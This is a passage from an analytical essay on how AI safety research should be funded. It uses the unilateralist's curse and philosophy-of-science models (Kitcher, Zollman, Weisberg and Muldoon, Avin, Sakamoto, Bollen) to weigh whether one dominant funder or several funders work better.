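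The example also assumes that all funders are equally skilled. A less skilled new foundation might approve 60% of good projects and 40% of bad ones. It would then add 1.8 good projects and 28.8 bad ones to those the original funder supports. That is 16 bad projects for each good one, compared with 7 if the new foundation were as skilled as the original funder.

Finally, the table overstates both the gains and the losses from adding funders, because real funders share information and so tend to make some of the same mistakes.

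### The unilateralist's curse

In the example, all bad projects are equally tempting, whereas in reality a slightly harmful project will fool more people than a disastrous one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) allow for this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, any one of several people can launch an initiative alone, and each wants to do so only if it would benefit everyone on balance. Nobody knows the initiative's true value, *V*. Each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative.

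If *V* is negative, a person acts by mistake when their error pushes the estimate above zero. If this happens with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *N* people acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for a polyarchy. In the table, errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the project's value is in the same units.

| Funders acting independently | Chance that someone backs a project worth −1 | Worth −2 | Worth −3 |
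|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 29% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 15 | 93% | 29% | 2.0% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 90% | 13% |

Harmful projects can go ahead in this model even though nobody is selfish or unusually optimistic, because the highest of several estimates tends to be too high, and the person who holds it is the one who acts. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

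The size of funders' errors matters as much as the number of funders. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that people have little data on rare disasters, so they rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions. If the spread of errors doubles, a funder is as likely to back a project worth −2 as it was to back one worth −1 before, and the chance that at least one of five funders backs the −2 project rises from 11% to 58%.

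Giving every funder a veto creates the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic funder decides. In the earlier example, five funders who must all agree would back only 17% of the good projects.

### How an AI safety grant could do harm

Venture capitalists usually lose no more than their investment when a startup fails. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) says it needs to be more careful than they are because a bad grant can leave the world worse off than no grant. It worries most about work that could significantly speed up AI progress, leaving less time to prepare. For example, a method that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably may also make them more profitable and attract more investment. The fund also worries about "safety-washing," in which weak safety work makes a dangerous system look respectable.

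In policy work, a badly written law can entrench the wrong rules, and a clumsy campaign can turn one political party against the whole subject. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Karnofsky, who thinks most things that touch policy have a high chance of doing harm. He includes technical research, because policymakers respond to how solvable the technical problems look. In a remark in *Quotes*, he says he fears both AI systems and the wrong people taking over the world, and that reducing one danger can increase the other.

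If he is right, the earlier example may be too generous to grantmakers. It assumes they approve good projects three and a half times as often as bad ones. If they can't tell which policy projects are harmful, they will approve good and bad ones at the same rate. Having fewer funders would then reduce the number of harmful projects only by reducing the number of projects of every kind.

A dominant AI safety funder also can't control what others fund. A commenter in *Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that people with potentially harmful ideas can often get money outside the movement. This is especially true of work that makes AI more capable, since companies and investors have far more to spend on it than philanthropists. Refusing a grant is more likely to stop a clumsy advocacy campaign or a careless public report, because these have no commercial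 sponsor.

### Three kinds of remedy

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias. They call this the principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it.

One remedy is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. Funders, for example, could simply ask why others rejected an applicant. But people who know the same facts can still disagree, and sometimes the information is dangerous to spread.

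Each funder can also raise its own bar. Before acting, a funder should ask what the project is probably worth given that everyone else judged it less favorably. Bostrom and colleagues work out the best bar when the true values of projects are also normally distributed around zero. With two funders, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

Raising the bar for funding blocks many harmful projects and surprisingly few good ones. With four funders and a bar of zero, the chance that someone backs a project worth −1 is about 50%. With a bar of 1, it drops to 9%, while a project worth +1 still has a 94% chance of finding a backer. The funders don't have to talk to each other, but each needs a rough idea of how many others could fund the project, and all must be willing to pass up projects they believe in.

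The last remedy is for funders to keep their own opinions but defer when acting, either by following an existing rule or by holding a majority vote. If a vote is impractical, each funder could go ahead only if it thought most of the others would approve. Majority voting does well in the paper's calculations because one person's extreme estimate can't decide the outcome.

Bostrom and colleagues warn that some people are unable to act only because they once decided that acting would be a mistake. In AI safety, a foundation that considers a line of research dangerous may never have hired anyone to make grants for it, so a vote among foundations active in that area would leave out the strongest critics.

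### A handful of funders who compare notes

Lewars, who wants several large foundations, accepts that the curse is a serious objection. He replied in July 2026 that it supports having a handful of professional funders instead of hundreds, but not having only one. He expects fewer than fifteen large funders in practice. He argues that if they share information, they will hardly be acting unilaterally, whereas a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. He adds that none of the remedies in the original paper gives power to a single decision-maker.

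That last claim is mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues say that letting any one member of the group decide would remove the curse, and they give the example of choosing the tallest person. In their calculations, this rule does nearly as well as having everyone raise their threshold for acting. They don't recommend it, because it offers no protection against the tallest person's own errors and few people would accept it. Still, it shows that a lone funder avoids the curse, though it can make ordinary mistakes.

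A field with only a handful of funders is also still exposed to harmful projects. If funders act independently, the chance that at least one backs a project worth −1 rises from 16% with one funder to 93% with fifteen. Going from fifteen to a hundred can add at most 7 more percentage points. For worse projects, having fifteen funders rather than a hundred makes a large difference, but the chance that at least one of them backs such a project is still much higher than with a single funder.

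The rest of Lewars's case depends on what the funders do after sharing information. If five of them follow a majority vote, they approve 84% of good projects and 6% of bad ones, compared with 70% and 20% for a lone funder. If one member ignores the vote, the group backs 90% of good projects and 22% of bad ones, which is still better than the lone funder unless the benefit of a good project is no greater than the harm of a bad one. If two members ignore it, the group backs 37% of bad projects. Sharing information without deferring to anyone would help only if it changed the most optimistic funder's mind.

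A lone funder can get some of the same protection by having more than one person judge each grant. If a Coefficient investigator and the colleague who signs off on the grant judged independently, they would approve only 4% of bad projects, but also only 49% of good ones. In practice, colleagues share files, priorities and a boss, so the second person catches fewer mistakes than an independent judge would. An outside funder is more likely to notice something different.

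### What happens when evaluators share their worries

The S-process offers some evidence on whether talking is enough to stop harmful projects. One of the six recommenders in an early round wrote that the group could easily end up funding projects that most of its members thought very harmful. The algorithm gave the most weight to the most enthusiastic recommender, and made little distinction between grants the others thought mediocre and grants they thought terrible. At first, any recommender could keep a grant off the public list by objecting to it, but the grant would still be paid. The recommenders unanimously gave up that power because not objecting to a grant would have looked like endorsing it.

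Discussion still made a difference. Some recommenders initially wanted to support organizations that others considered harmful, but many of those organizations received no money. The same recommender saw real cooperation and some excessive caution. The main track still had six recommenders in 2026, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, so the quality of these discussions still matters.

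Regranting programs have used a more formal safeguard, in which many people look for good projects and a central reviewer can reject dangerous ones. The Future Fund, a foundation that closed in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, gave regrantors great independence but screened their recommendations, mainly for risk of harm and conflicts of interest. Manifund, another regranting program, can veto any regrantor's grant.

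Suppose 5 of the 90 bad projects in the earlier example are harmful and the other 85 merely waste money. A lone funder would back 7 good projects, 17 wasteful ones and 1 harmful one. Five independent funders would back 10 good, 57 wasteful and 3.4 harmful projects. If a reviewer then caught 80% of the harmful projects but wrongly blocked 10% of the rest, 9 good projects, 51 wasteful ones and 0.7 harmful ones would remain. Compared with the lone funder, five funders with a reviewer would support more good projects and fewer harmful ones, but also 34 more wasteful ones.

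If the reviewer faces no penalty for a false alarm but would be embarrassed by a scandal, they will probably block too many projects. Giving several reviewers a veto would make this worse, because the most fearful one could block any project. A single reviewer who has to give reasons, and whom a majority of funders can overrule, would be safer.

### Missed successes and irreversible harm

Unilateral action has also succeeded in the past. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have done more harm than good if people had always followed it. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against doing so. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues caution that people may remember lone successes better than lone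 failures. They also suggest that past societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful corrective.

AI safety has a recent example in ControlAI, which campaigns for binding regulation of powerful AI. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) recalls that some people warned the group of "downside risks" and told it to concentrate on current issues. In a little over a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. That's strong evidence that the group could win support. A field that gave every cautious insider a veto might never have found this out. The result is weaker evidence about the feared harm, since a backlash could take longer to appear and Alfour is describing his own side's success.

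The danger of the curse depends largely on whether later checks can catch a bad decision. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should usually send it on to the next stage, because later trials are designed to catch dangers. He thinks the curse matters most where society has no such protection, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he thinks future AI fits all three categories.

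Many AI safety grants nevertheless resemble the malaria drug. If a funder gives a researcher $100,000 to try an odd idea for interpreting AI systems and it fails, the researcher can stop and other funders can decline to continue it. The main danger is missing a success, so the field gains from several funders who can each say yes. But a funder can't undo the publication of a dangerous technique, or easily repair the damage if an advertising campaign makes AI safety a partisan cause. When others have refused to fund a project like these, a funder who wants to go ahead should first find out why, and should accept a majority decision or a central veto even if it still disagrees.

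## How should researchers be divided among rival approaches?

Majority votes and vetoes can stop dangerous projects, but they also tend to send money to whichever line of research most experts currently prefer. If that line fails, nobody will have worked on the right one. Philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of this problem, which bear on one of the main claims for concentration, that a funder who can see the whole field will divide researchers among rival approaches better than they would divide themselves.

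### Why the favorite shouldn't get everyone

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) tells a story about chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it or build models by guesswork. They all agree that the photographs offer each chemist better odds, so they all use them. They never find the structure, because only model building could have revealed it.

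Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if its members had pursued different approaches. Kitcher saw a real example in the theory of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected it because physics seemed to rule out any force strong enough to move continents. A few, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing it anyway. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if the evidence at the time was against them.

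Suppose ten researchers can each work on one of two approaches, A or B, and exactly one approach is right. Based on the evidence, A has a 60% chance of being right and B has a 40% chance. Researchers on the wrong approach find nothing. If *n* researchers work on the right approach, their chance of finding the answer is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 30% for one researcher, 76% for four, 88% for six and 97% for ten.

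If all ten researchers choose A, they succeed 58% of the time (0.6 × 97%). If six choose A and four choose B, they succeed 83% of the time (0.6 × 88% + 0.4 × 76%). Moving four researchers to B lowers A's chance of success only a little and gives B a good chance when it had none.

Kitcher used a curve of the same form to work out how many people the favorite should get: (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*. Here *N* is the number of researchers, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of the two approaches, and *k* measures how quickly an approach responds to extra people. In the example *k* is about 0.36, and the formula gives 5.6 people, or six in whole numbers. The best split moves closer to even with a bigger workforce or quicker progress per person.

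The table shows how often each split succeeds when A's true chance is 60%. The last column shows what a planner would have to believe about A to choose that split.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance of success | Planner's belief that A is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 58% | Over 96% |
| 9 | 1 | 70% | 92% to 96% |
| 8 | 2 | 77% | 86% to 92% |
| 7 | 3 | 81% | 74% to 86% |
| 6 | 4 | 83% | 59% to 74% |
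| 5 | 5 | 83% | 41% to 59% |
| 4 | 6 | 81% | 26% to 41% |

Kitcher imagined a "philosopher-monarch" who controls the whole scientific workforce and has "an unerring eye for detecting the objective merits of theories." A real funder can't judge theories that accurately, but small errors do little harm. A planner who estimates A's chances at 70% still chooses the best split. But one who estimates them at 95% assigns nine people to A and succeeds 70% of the time, losing more than half of the 25-point gain from dividing the group well.

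Overconfidence can do more damage than picking the wrong favorite. A planner who puts A at only 40% still succeeds 81% of the time, because they keep plenty of people on both approaches, while a planner who is nearly certain of their favorite is hardly better than no planner. A central funder can therefore help a great deal if it is well calibrated, meaning that things it considers 60% likely happen about 60% of the time.

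In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did about half of the work in AI safety. With hindsight, more people in the field should have been studying deep learning.

### Rewards that spread researchers out

A field can get most of the benefit of a good planner without having one. Kitcher imagined a second community of chemists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance at the prize. When all ten researchers use method A, each has a 5.8% chance of winning, while the first to switch to B would have a 12% chance. People keep switching until seven use A and three use B, because then nobody can gain by moving. With that split, the community makes the discovery 81% of the time, two percentage points less than with the best split.

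Science has a similar reward in the priority rule, which credits a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close others were. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained the rule as a way of allocating resources among research programs to society's benefit, and argued that it works especially well when a second success adds little to the first. Once chemists know a molecule's structure, for example, finding it again is of little use. AI safety fits this pattern less well. A second way to detect that an AI system is hiding its intentions would be valuable, since the first might fail, but its inventor might get much less credit.

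*Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) later examined how the rule can go wrong. In the ten-researcher example, it fails if everyone mistakenly puts A at 80%. Each researcher then expects a 7.8% chance of the prize by staying with A and only 6% by being the first to try B, so nobody moves and the group succeeds 58% of the time. A planner with the same mistaken belief would still send three people to B and succeed 81% of the time.

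Letting researchers choose for themselves can work well when they disagree. Suppose each researcher independently has a 60% chance of preferring A and follows that preference. The group then succeeds 81% of the time on average, with no planner or prize. But if the researchers all trained together and share the same overconfidence, a planner who deliberately spreads them out may do better.

Kitcher also considered approaches that need a critical mass of researchers. Suppose there are 20 researchers, and the chances of success are still 60% for A and 40% for B. Eight people are enough to give an approach its full chance of success, while one person gives it only 4% of that chance. If all 20 work on A, each has a 3% chance at the prize, and anyone who switched to B alone would have a 1.7% chance. But if four people switched together, each of the four would have a 5% chance, and the field's chance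 of success would rise from 60% to 80%.

Kitcher concluded that some "local autocracy" can be useful, because a laboratory director can move a whole team at once. A grantmaker who pays for a new team can do the same. This is a good argument for large grants, but any funder with enough money for one team can make such a grant.

A field should sometimes unite behind one theory. In another of Kitcher's models, researchers choose between two theories, and developing the true one together is worth more than finding out which is true. Suppose a united field gains 100 points if its theory is true and loses 100 if it is false. A divided field gains 50 points if it settles the question, which it has a 70% chance of doing, and nothing otherwise. Dividing is then worth 35 points on average. Uniting behind the likelier theory is worth an average of 20 points if that theory has a 60% chance of being true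 and 60 points if it has an 80% chance. The field should therefore unite once that chance exceeds about 68%.

### When bad news travels too fast

In Kitcher's model, researchers know the odds and recognize the right answer when they find it. In practice, researchers learn from one another and revise their views as results come in. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) showed how this can lead a whole community to abandon the better approach.

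He began with four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists try it. By bad luck, each gets a result that would occur 40% of the time if the new treatment were better and 60% if it were worse. If all four see both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. They all now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at 56% and run another trial.

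Zollman's simulations extend this to larger groups using a two-armed bandit problem, in which researchers repeatedly choose between two treatments. Everyone knows that the old treatment works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but the researchers know only that its rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each starts with a random degree of confidence in the new treatment. In each round, every researcher runs 1,000 trials of the treatment they currently prefer, then uses Bayes' rule to update their confidence based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to. Trials of the old treatment provide no evidence about the new one, so if everyone gives up on the new treatment, they never correct the mistake.

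Zollman compared three networks of researchers. In a ring, each researcher hears from two neighbors. A wheel adds links from one researcher to everyone else, and in a complete network everyone hears from everyone. The more links a network had, the faster it settled on a treatment, but the less often it chose the better one. After disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed treatments in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network of that size. In the sparser network, a run of unlucky results reached fewer researchers, so someone was more likely to keep testing the new treatment.

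In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman showed that stubbornness can have the same benefit, because a few bad results won't change the mind of someone who starts with a strong belief. Both remedies work by creating transient diversity, a period in which a community pursues several approaches long enough to find out which is best. Wu and O'Connor stress in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022) that this period has to end. When researchers are both stubborn and poorly connected, they can learn so slowly that they hardly ever agree.

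Zollman's main historical example is the stomach ulcer. In the early twentieth century, scientists debated whether acid or bacteria were the main cause. A 1954 study convinced them that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach. The study was flawed, but the consensus lasted until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed in the 1980s that bacteria were to blame.

When funders share evaluations, one discouraging report may lead them all to drop an approach that deserved another trial. A dominant funder creates a similar risk even if it shares nothing, because one internal report can affect most of the field's money.

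### How often the effect appears

Poor communication helps only when the problem is hard. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model under many more conditions, with at least 10,000 simulations of each. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage over the complete network was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

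A treatment that works 50.1% of the time will have fewer than 500 successes in 1,000 trials about 46% of the time, and each such result counts against it. If the treatment works 52.5% of the time, this happens only about 5% of the time. Misleading results are then too rare to turn a whole community against the treatment, even if everyone hears about them.

Larger communities also make fewer mistakes because they collect more data. With 100 researchers and the tiny difference between treatments that Zollman originally used, the complete network chose correctly 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the ring took 1,977. Gaining less than one percentage point of accuracy does not justify so long a delay, especially in a field that is short of time.

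Rosenstock and colleagues found that poor communication helps only when the community is small, each batch of data is small, and the options are nearly equal. Even then, they thought it odd to respond to a shortage of good data by sharing less of it. They preferred to have some people keep testing the unpopular option, or to require more evidence before anyone drops it.

A related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this advice. In it, eight researchers sometimes try the option they currently think is worse. The ring does better than the complete network when they do this 5% of the time, but the complete network does better at 35%, because they keep testing both options and everyone can learn from the results.

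In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of this research, Zollman (2025) also concludes that whether more connections help depends on the problem. In models where people only combine opinions they already hold, groups do best when their more reliable members have more connections. This favors giving good experts extra influence.

AI safety probably counts as a hard problem, since success with today's systems is weak evidence that a method will work on much more capable ones. But AI safety researchers often can't count each trial as a success or a failure, as the researchers in Zollman's models can. The models therefore point to a danger for the field without showing how large it is.

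### Paying for variety

If a community needs someone to test the unpopular option, each researcher would rather let others do it and learn from their results. Kummerfeld and Zollman saw this as a reason for funding bodies to support exploration, and Wu and O'Connor agree.

Wu and O'Connor compared several ways of keeping rival approaches alive, and found that many work in models but would be bad policy. For example, distrust between groups can slow down a premature consensus, but too much makes learning worse. They would limit communication only in special cases, such as the Event Horizon Telescope's work to photograph a black hole, where four teams produced images separately so that one team's mistakes wouldn't spread to the others. Wu and O'Connor generally prefer using funding to coordinate research, requiring companies to share their findings, and supporting researchers whom their fields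 have tended to ignore.

They suggest that funders give most of their money to the most promising approaches and smaller amounts to the others. When experts disagree about what is promising, a funder could hold a lottery in which better-rated proposals have better odds. Some laboratories can't easily change topics because of their equipment and training, so a few working on unpopular approaches may need long-term grants to survive. Their researchers may also deserve extra compensation, since they are less likely to get credit for a discovery.

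This advice partly supports concentration, because Wu and O'Connor expect coordination to be easier when one or a few sources supply most of the money. But they think separate funders can coordinate too. If one devotes all its money to a single topic, the others can fund different ones. They also warn that whoever divides the money may not know how much each approach deserves, since scientists often disagree about what the evidence shows.

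An approach can also be worth studying after it has clearly lost to a rival. Wu and O'Connor imagine a drug that is worse than the standard treatment on its own but extremely effective when combined with a third therapy. If everyone stops studying the drug, nobody will discover the combination.

Bandit models also start with a fixed list of options, whereas a young field still has to find some of its approaches. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie worries that modern science is too conservative to find new approaches well when studying threats to human survival. He contrasts "cold" searches, which work methodically through ideas close to familiar ones, with "hot" searches, which jump to distant ideas. A community of cautious researchers can still explore widely if its members start from very different ideas. A funder could encourage this exploration by choosing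 grantmakers and grantees with different backgrounds, as well as by funding unusual projects.

Lu Hong and Scott Page found in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) that a team chosen at random from a diverse pool did better than a team of the best individual performers. Page's explanation, reported in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, is that the best solvers tend to think alike, which can make them less effective as a group. The formal proof takes this to an extreme by assuming a pool so large that the best team consists of copies of a single solver. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called the arguments "fundamentally flawed." A later replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may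 sometimes beat ability, but that the original models don't reliably show when. Hong and Page's result is therefore no reason to prefer ten randomly chosen donors to ten experts.

### Who pays and who can refuse

In the models of Kitcher and Zollman, researchers can work on whatever they choose without needing a grant. Kitcher's prize seekers spread out because the first person to try B has a good chance of winning. In a field with a dominant funder, that person also needs the funder's approval. If the funder refuses and there is no other money, the field's chance of success stays at 58%, however many researchers would like to switch.

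A small independent donor can then do a lot of good, if it is willing to disagree with the dominant funder. Suppose the dominant funder has put all ten researchers on A, and the donor can pay for an eleventh. Another person on A would raise the field's chance of success by half a percentage point, while one person on B would raise it by 12 points. Those 12 points are nearly half of what the dominant funder could gain by dividing its ten researchers perfectly.

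Zollman explains how copying can hide disagreement. People take turns privately drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. Suppose the first person says red, which means they drew at least two red marbles. If the second person drew two blue and one red, the combined evidence is either evenly balanced or favors red, so they may reasonably say red too. Before long, everyone says red whatever they draw, and later announcements add no information. Likewise, ten donors who back an approach because earlier donors did may provide ten times the money based on only one or two people's judgment.

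In the ten-researcher example, work on B can at worst waste people's time. A funder would have a good reason to keep everyone off B if the work could do serious harm, but not merely because B looks less likely to succeed.

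## What happens in models where a central funder chooses?

Kitcher's chemists chose between two methods and could switch without asking anyone for funding. A funder in a young field must choose among thousands of possible projects, most of them untried. Philosophers of science have simulated this larger problem, and in some of their models a central body decides who gets to do research.

### A map of possible projects

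These simulations grew out of the model in Weisberg and Muldoon's *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). An epistemic landscape is a map of the approaches scientists could take to one topic. Each point represents an approach, which combines a research question, instruments, a method of analysis and background theories. Similar approaches lie close together, and a point's height represents the scientific significance of what a researcher would find using that approach.

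Weisberg and Muldoon used a grid of 101 by 101 points, flat except for two hills. Researchers started at random places on the flat ground and moved according to one of three rules. "Controls" looked for higher ground and ignored everyone else. "Followers" preferred neighboring points that someone had already visited, and "mavericks" preferred unvisited ones.

Ten mavericks found both summits 99% of the time, in an average of 80 rounds. Ten controls did so 95% of the time but took an average of 6,075 rounds, and ten followers never did. A community of 400 followers explored 17% of the hills, and adding ten mavericks raised this to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks lead followers to explore more. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they thought the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

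Much of this came from programming errors. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the code used "greater than or equal to" where the followers' rule required "greater than". As a result, a lone follower on flat ground would step back and forth between two points forever, because the point it had just left was already visited and equally high. A different error made the controls stand still 98% of the time on flat ground.

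With the errors fixed, ten controls found both summits every time, in 107 rounds on average, while ten mavericks succeeded only 75% of the time. The mavericks also no longer stimulated others to explore. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills alone and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them, so any gain for the community came from the mavericks' own work. Alexander and colleagues also tried more rugged landscapes, where changing one belief can alter the value of many others. On these, copying other people's successes made no difference to how well researchers did in the end.

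Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, also blamed implausible modeling choices for the original results. But she built another landscape model in which explorers and followers benefit from dividing the work under some conditions. The case for mavericks therefore depends on details of the model, and nobody knows the shape of the real landscape in AI safety or any other field.

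### Adding a funder

In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, researchers choose where to explore. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* (2017) gives that choice to a single funding body. All researchers in Avin's model follow the same rule and have the same ability, so any difference in results comes from how the funder selects them.

Each year, some grants end. The researchers who held them move to the best neighboring project and apply for more money, alongside newcomers whose projects lie at random points on the map. The funder makes one new grant for each that ended, so about one applicant in five succeeds, and the rest leave the field. Grants last two to seven years, and each simulation covers 50 years.

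The landscape also changes as people work on it. When a researcher finishes a project, its significance drops to zero, because there is little value in making the same discovery twice. A major discovery lowers the value of similar projects and opens a new avenue of research, which appears as a new hill at a random place on the landscape.

Avin compared five ways of choosing among applicants.

| Selection rule | Who gets the money | What it represents |
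|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | Applicants whose projects would be worth most if completed today | An ideal that no funder can reach |
| Past success | Applicants with the best projects among those close to earlier work | Peer review |
| Past funding | Existing grantees only | A closed circle |
| Lottery | Applicants drawn at random | Proposals to replace peer review with chance |
| "Triage" | Half by past success, half by lottery among distant projects | A mixed system |

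Under the past-success rule, the funder knows the exact value of any project within two steps of one that somebody has worked on, and won't consider anything farther away. Each researcher's work reveals 21 projects, and there is one researcher for every 200 projects, so at the start the funder can judge at most about a tenth of the map. Avin based this short range on a study by Boudreau and colleagues, who found that reviewers' scores fall sharply when more than 70% of a proposal's key terms are new to the literature.

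An earlier draft, *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour*, compares a small landscape of 50 by 50 projects with a large one of 500 by 500. On the small landscape, choosing projects by past success, by past funding or by lottery gave similar results, though the lottery did slightly worse because it ignored useful information. Past funding did a little better than past success, possibly because choosing the most promising known projects crowds researchers together, so that one breakthrough makes all the work near it less valuable.

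On the large landscape, the lottery did much better than either. New hills usually appeared where the funder couldn't see them, and only the lottery sent anyone there. The large landscape also had fewer researchers per project, which left more of it unexplored. But when Avin later kept that ratio constant, the choice of rule still mattered a great deal on landscapes of 100 by 100 or larger.

On large landscapes with all three kinds of change, the lottery and triage did about as well as perfect foresight. Even a funder with perfect foresight knows only what a project is worth today, and other people's discoveries may reduce its value before the grant ends. Avin also varied how far the funder could see. The lottery beat funding by past success when the funder could see two or three steps, and triage kept an advantage even at four or five. Each comparison averages only five runs and measures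 significance in arbitrary units, so the order of the rules is more informative than the gaps between them.

Funders often prefer peer review because it seems safer. When the only change in the model was that finished projects lost their value, choosing by past success did produce fewer worthless grants than the lottery. Most of that advantage disappeared when all three kinds of change were included. Choosing by past success and choosing by past funding also both had high renewal rates and low output over the 50 years. A funder that takes frequent renewals as a sign of good choices could therefore be mistaking a narrow search for good judgment.

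### A lottery or a small grant for everyone

One of Avin's assumptions considerably favors the lottery. In his model, anyone who misses a grant leaves at once and is replaced by a newcomer whose project could be anywhere on the map, so turning people away brings in new ideas. In reality, most newcomers train with people already in the field and start on similar work.

*Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto, 2023) changed this assumption and added an alternative, baseline funding, which gives every researcher the same small amount. The model has 20 researchers and 50 units of money per round. Part of the money goes to the five who achieved most in the previous round. The rest goes either to five lottery winners or to all 20 researchers equally. Anyone who does no research for two rounds in a row leaves.

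Suppose the top performers get 60% of the money, which leaves 20 units. A lottery gives four units to each of five winners, while baseline funding gives everyone one unit. By Sakamoto's formula, a researcher too far from any hill to ever win the competition lasts about 3 rounds on average with the lottery and 10 with baseline funding. The extra rounds give more people time to reach a hill that nobody has found.

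Baseline funding does clearly better than the lottery when fewer than about one in five newcomers come from other fields with unrelated ideas. Above that share, the two are about equal, with the lottery slightly ahead. When no outsiders arrive at all, spending anything on a lottery is worse than giving all the money to the top performers, but some baseline funding still helps. In that case, the best share for top performers is 60% to 80% over a short period and only 20% to 40% over a long one, because exploration takes time to produce results.

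Sakamoto acknowledges that equal shares might be too small to pay for any research, though this would hardly be a problem in AI safety. If Coefficient divided $1 billion equally among the roughly 1,400 people whom Abramovitch estimated to be working in the field full-time, each would get over $700,000. Deciding who qualifies would be harder, since many more people would call themselves AI safety researchers if the title came with a grant. Someone would have to check their competence, and whoever did so would be choosing whom to fund.

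There is also a practical argument for lotteries. Sakamoto describes a study of Australian medical grants by Graves and colleagues, who resampled the reviewers' scores to simulate 1,000 panels. Of 620 proposals that had won funding, only 255 won every time. If many close cases already depend on luck, drawing lots among them would lose little and could save reviewers' time. But it may not save applicants time. Sakamoto cites another study in which applicants spent just as long on their proposals after a funder introduced a lottery.

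Bedessem (2019), in *Should we fund research randomly?*, objects that funders who use lotteries give up on judgment too soon. He argues that few projects are so isolated that nobody can tell whether they are interesting. His example is George Beadle and Edward Tatum, who studied how genes relate to enzymes by growing a mold without certain nutrients. The nutrients they chose were vitamins that food companies wanted to measure, so people in two different fields had reasons to value the work. If Bedessem is right, a project that one funder can't judge may be easy for someone else to judge, and it makes more sense to find that person than to draw lots. He suggests that decentralized selection might do better than either peer review or a lottery.

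### Making every researcher a funder

Bedessem points to a highly decentralized scheme proposed in *Collective allocation of science funding* (Bollen, Crandall and colleagues, 2013). Every qualified scientist would receive the same base amount each year and would have to pass on a fixed share of everything they receive to other scientists.

With a base of $100,000 and a share of 50%, a scientist who gets $200,000 from colleagues has $300,000. She spends $150,000 on her own research and gives away the other $150,000. Scientists whom others admire therefore get more money and more say over who else gets it. If the base is *B* and the share given away is *F*, the average scientist's yearly total settles at *B*/(1 − *F*), or $200,000 here. Half of that goes to colleagues, so average spending on research is still $100,000.

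Bollen and colleagues simulated the scheme with 867,872 published scientists, assuming that each would give money to the people they had recently cited. The resulting distribution had a few very large recipients, much like that of the NSF and the NIH. Its correlation with real funding for individual scientists was only 0.27, which means that one set of figures explains about 7% of the variation in the other. That is too weak to support the paper's description of the two as highly similar. Even a close match would show only that the scheme reproduces existing funding more cheaply, because the simulation didn't measure discoveries.

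The scheme keeps one source of money while giving thousands of people a say in spending it. Regranting does this on a smaller scale. In AI safety, the main difficulty would be conflicts of interest. Bollen and colleagues suggest that scientists might be barred from giving to their advisers, close collaborators and colleagues at the same institution. In a field this small, that could exclude most of the people whose work a researcher knows well enough to judge. Newcomers would also receive only the base amount until others had heard of them.

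### How a funder can change a field's conclusions

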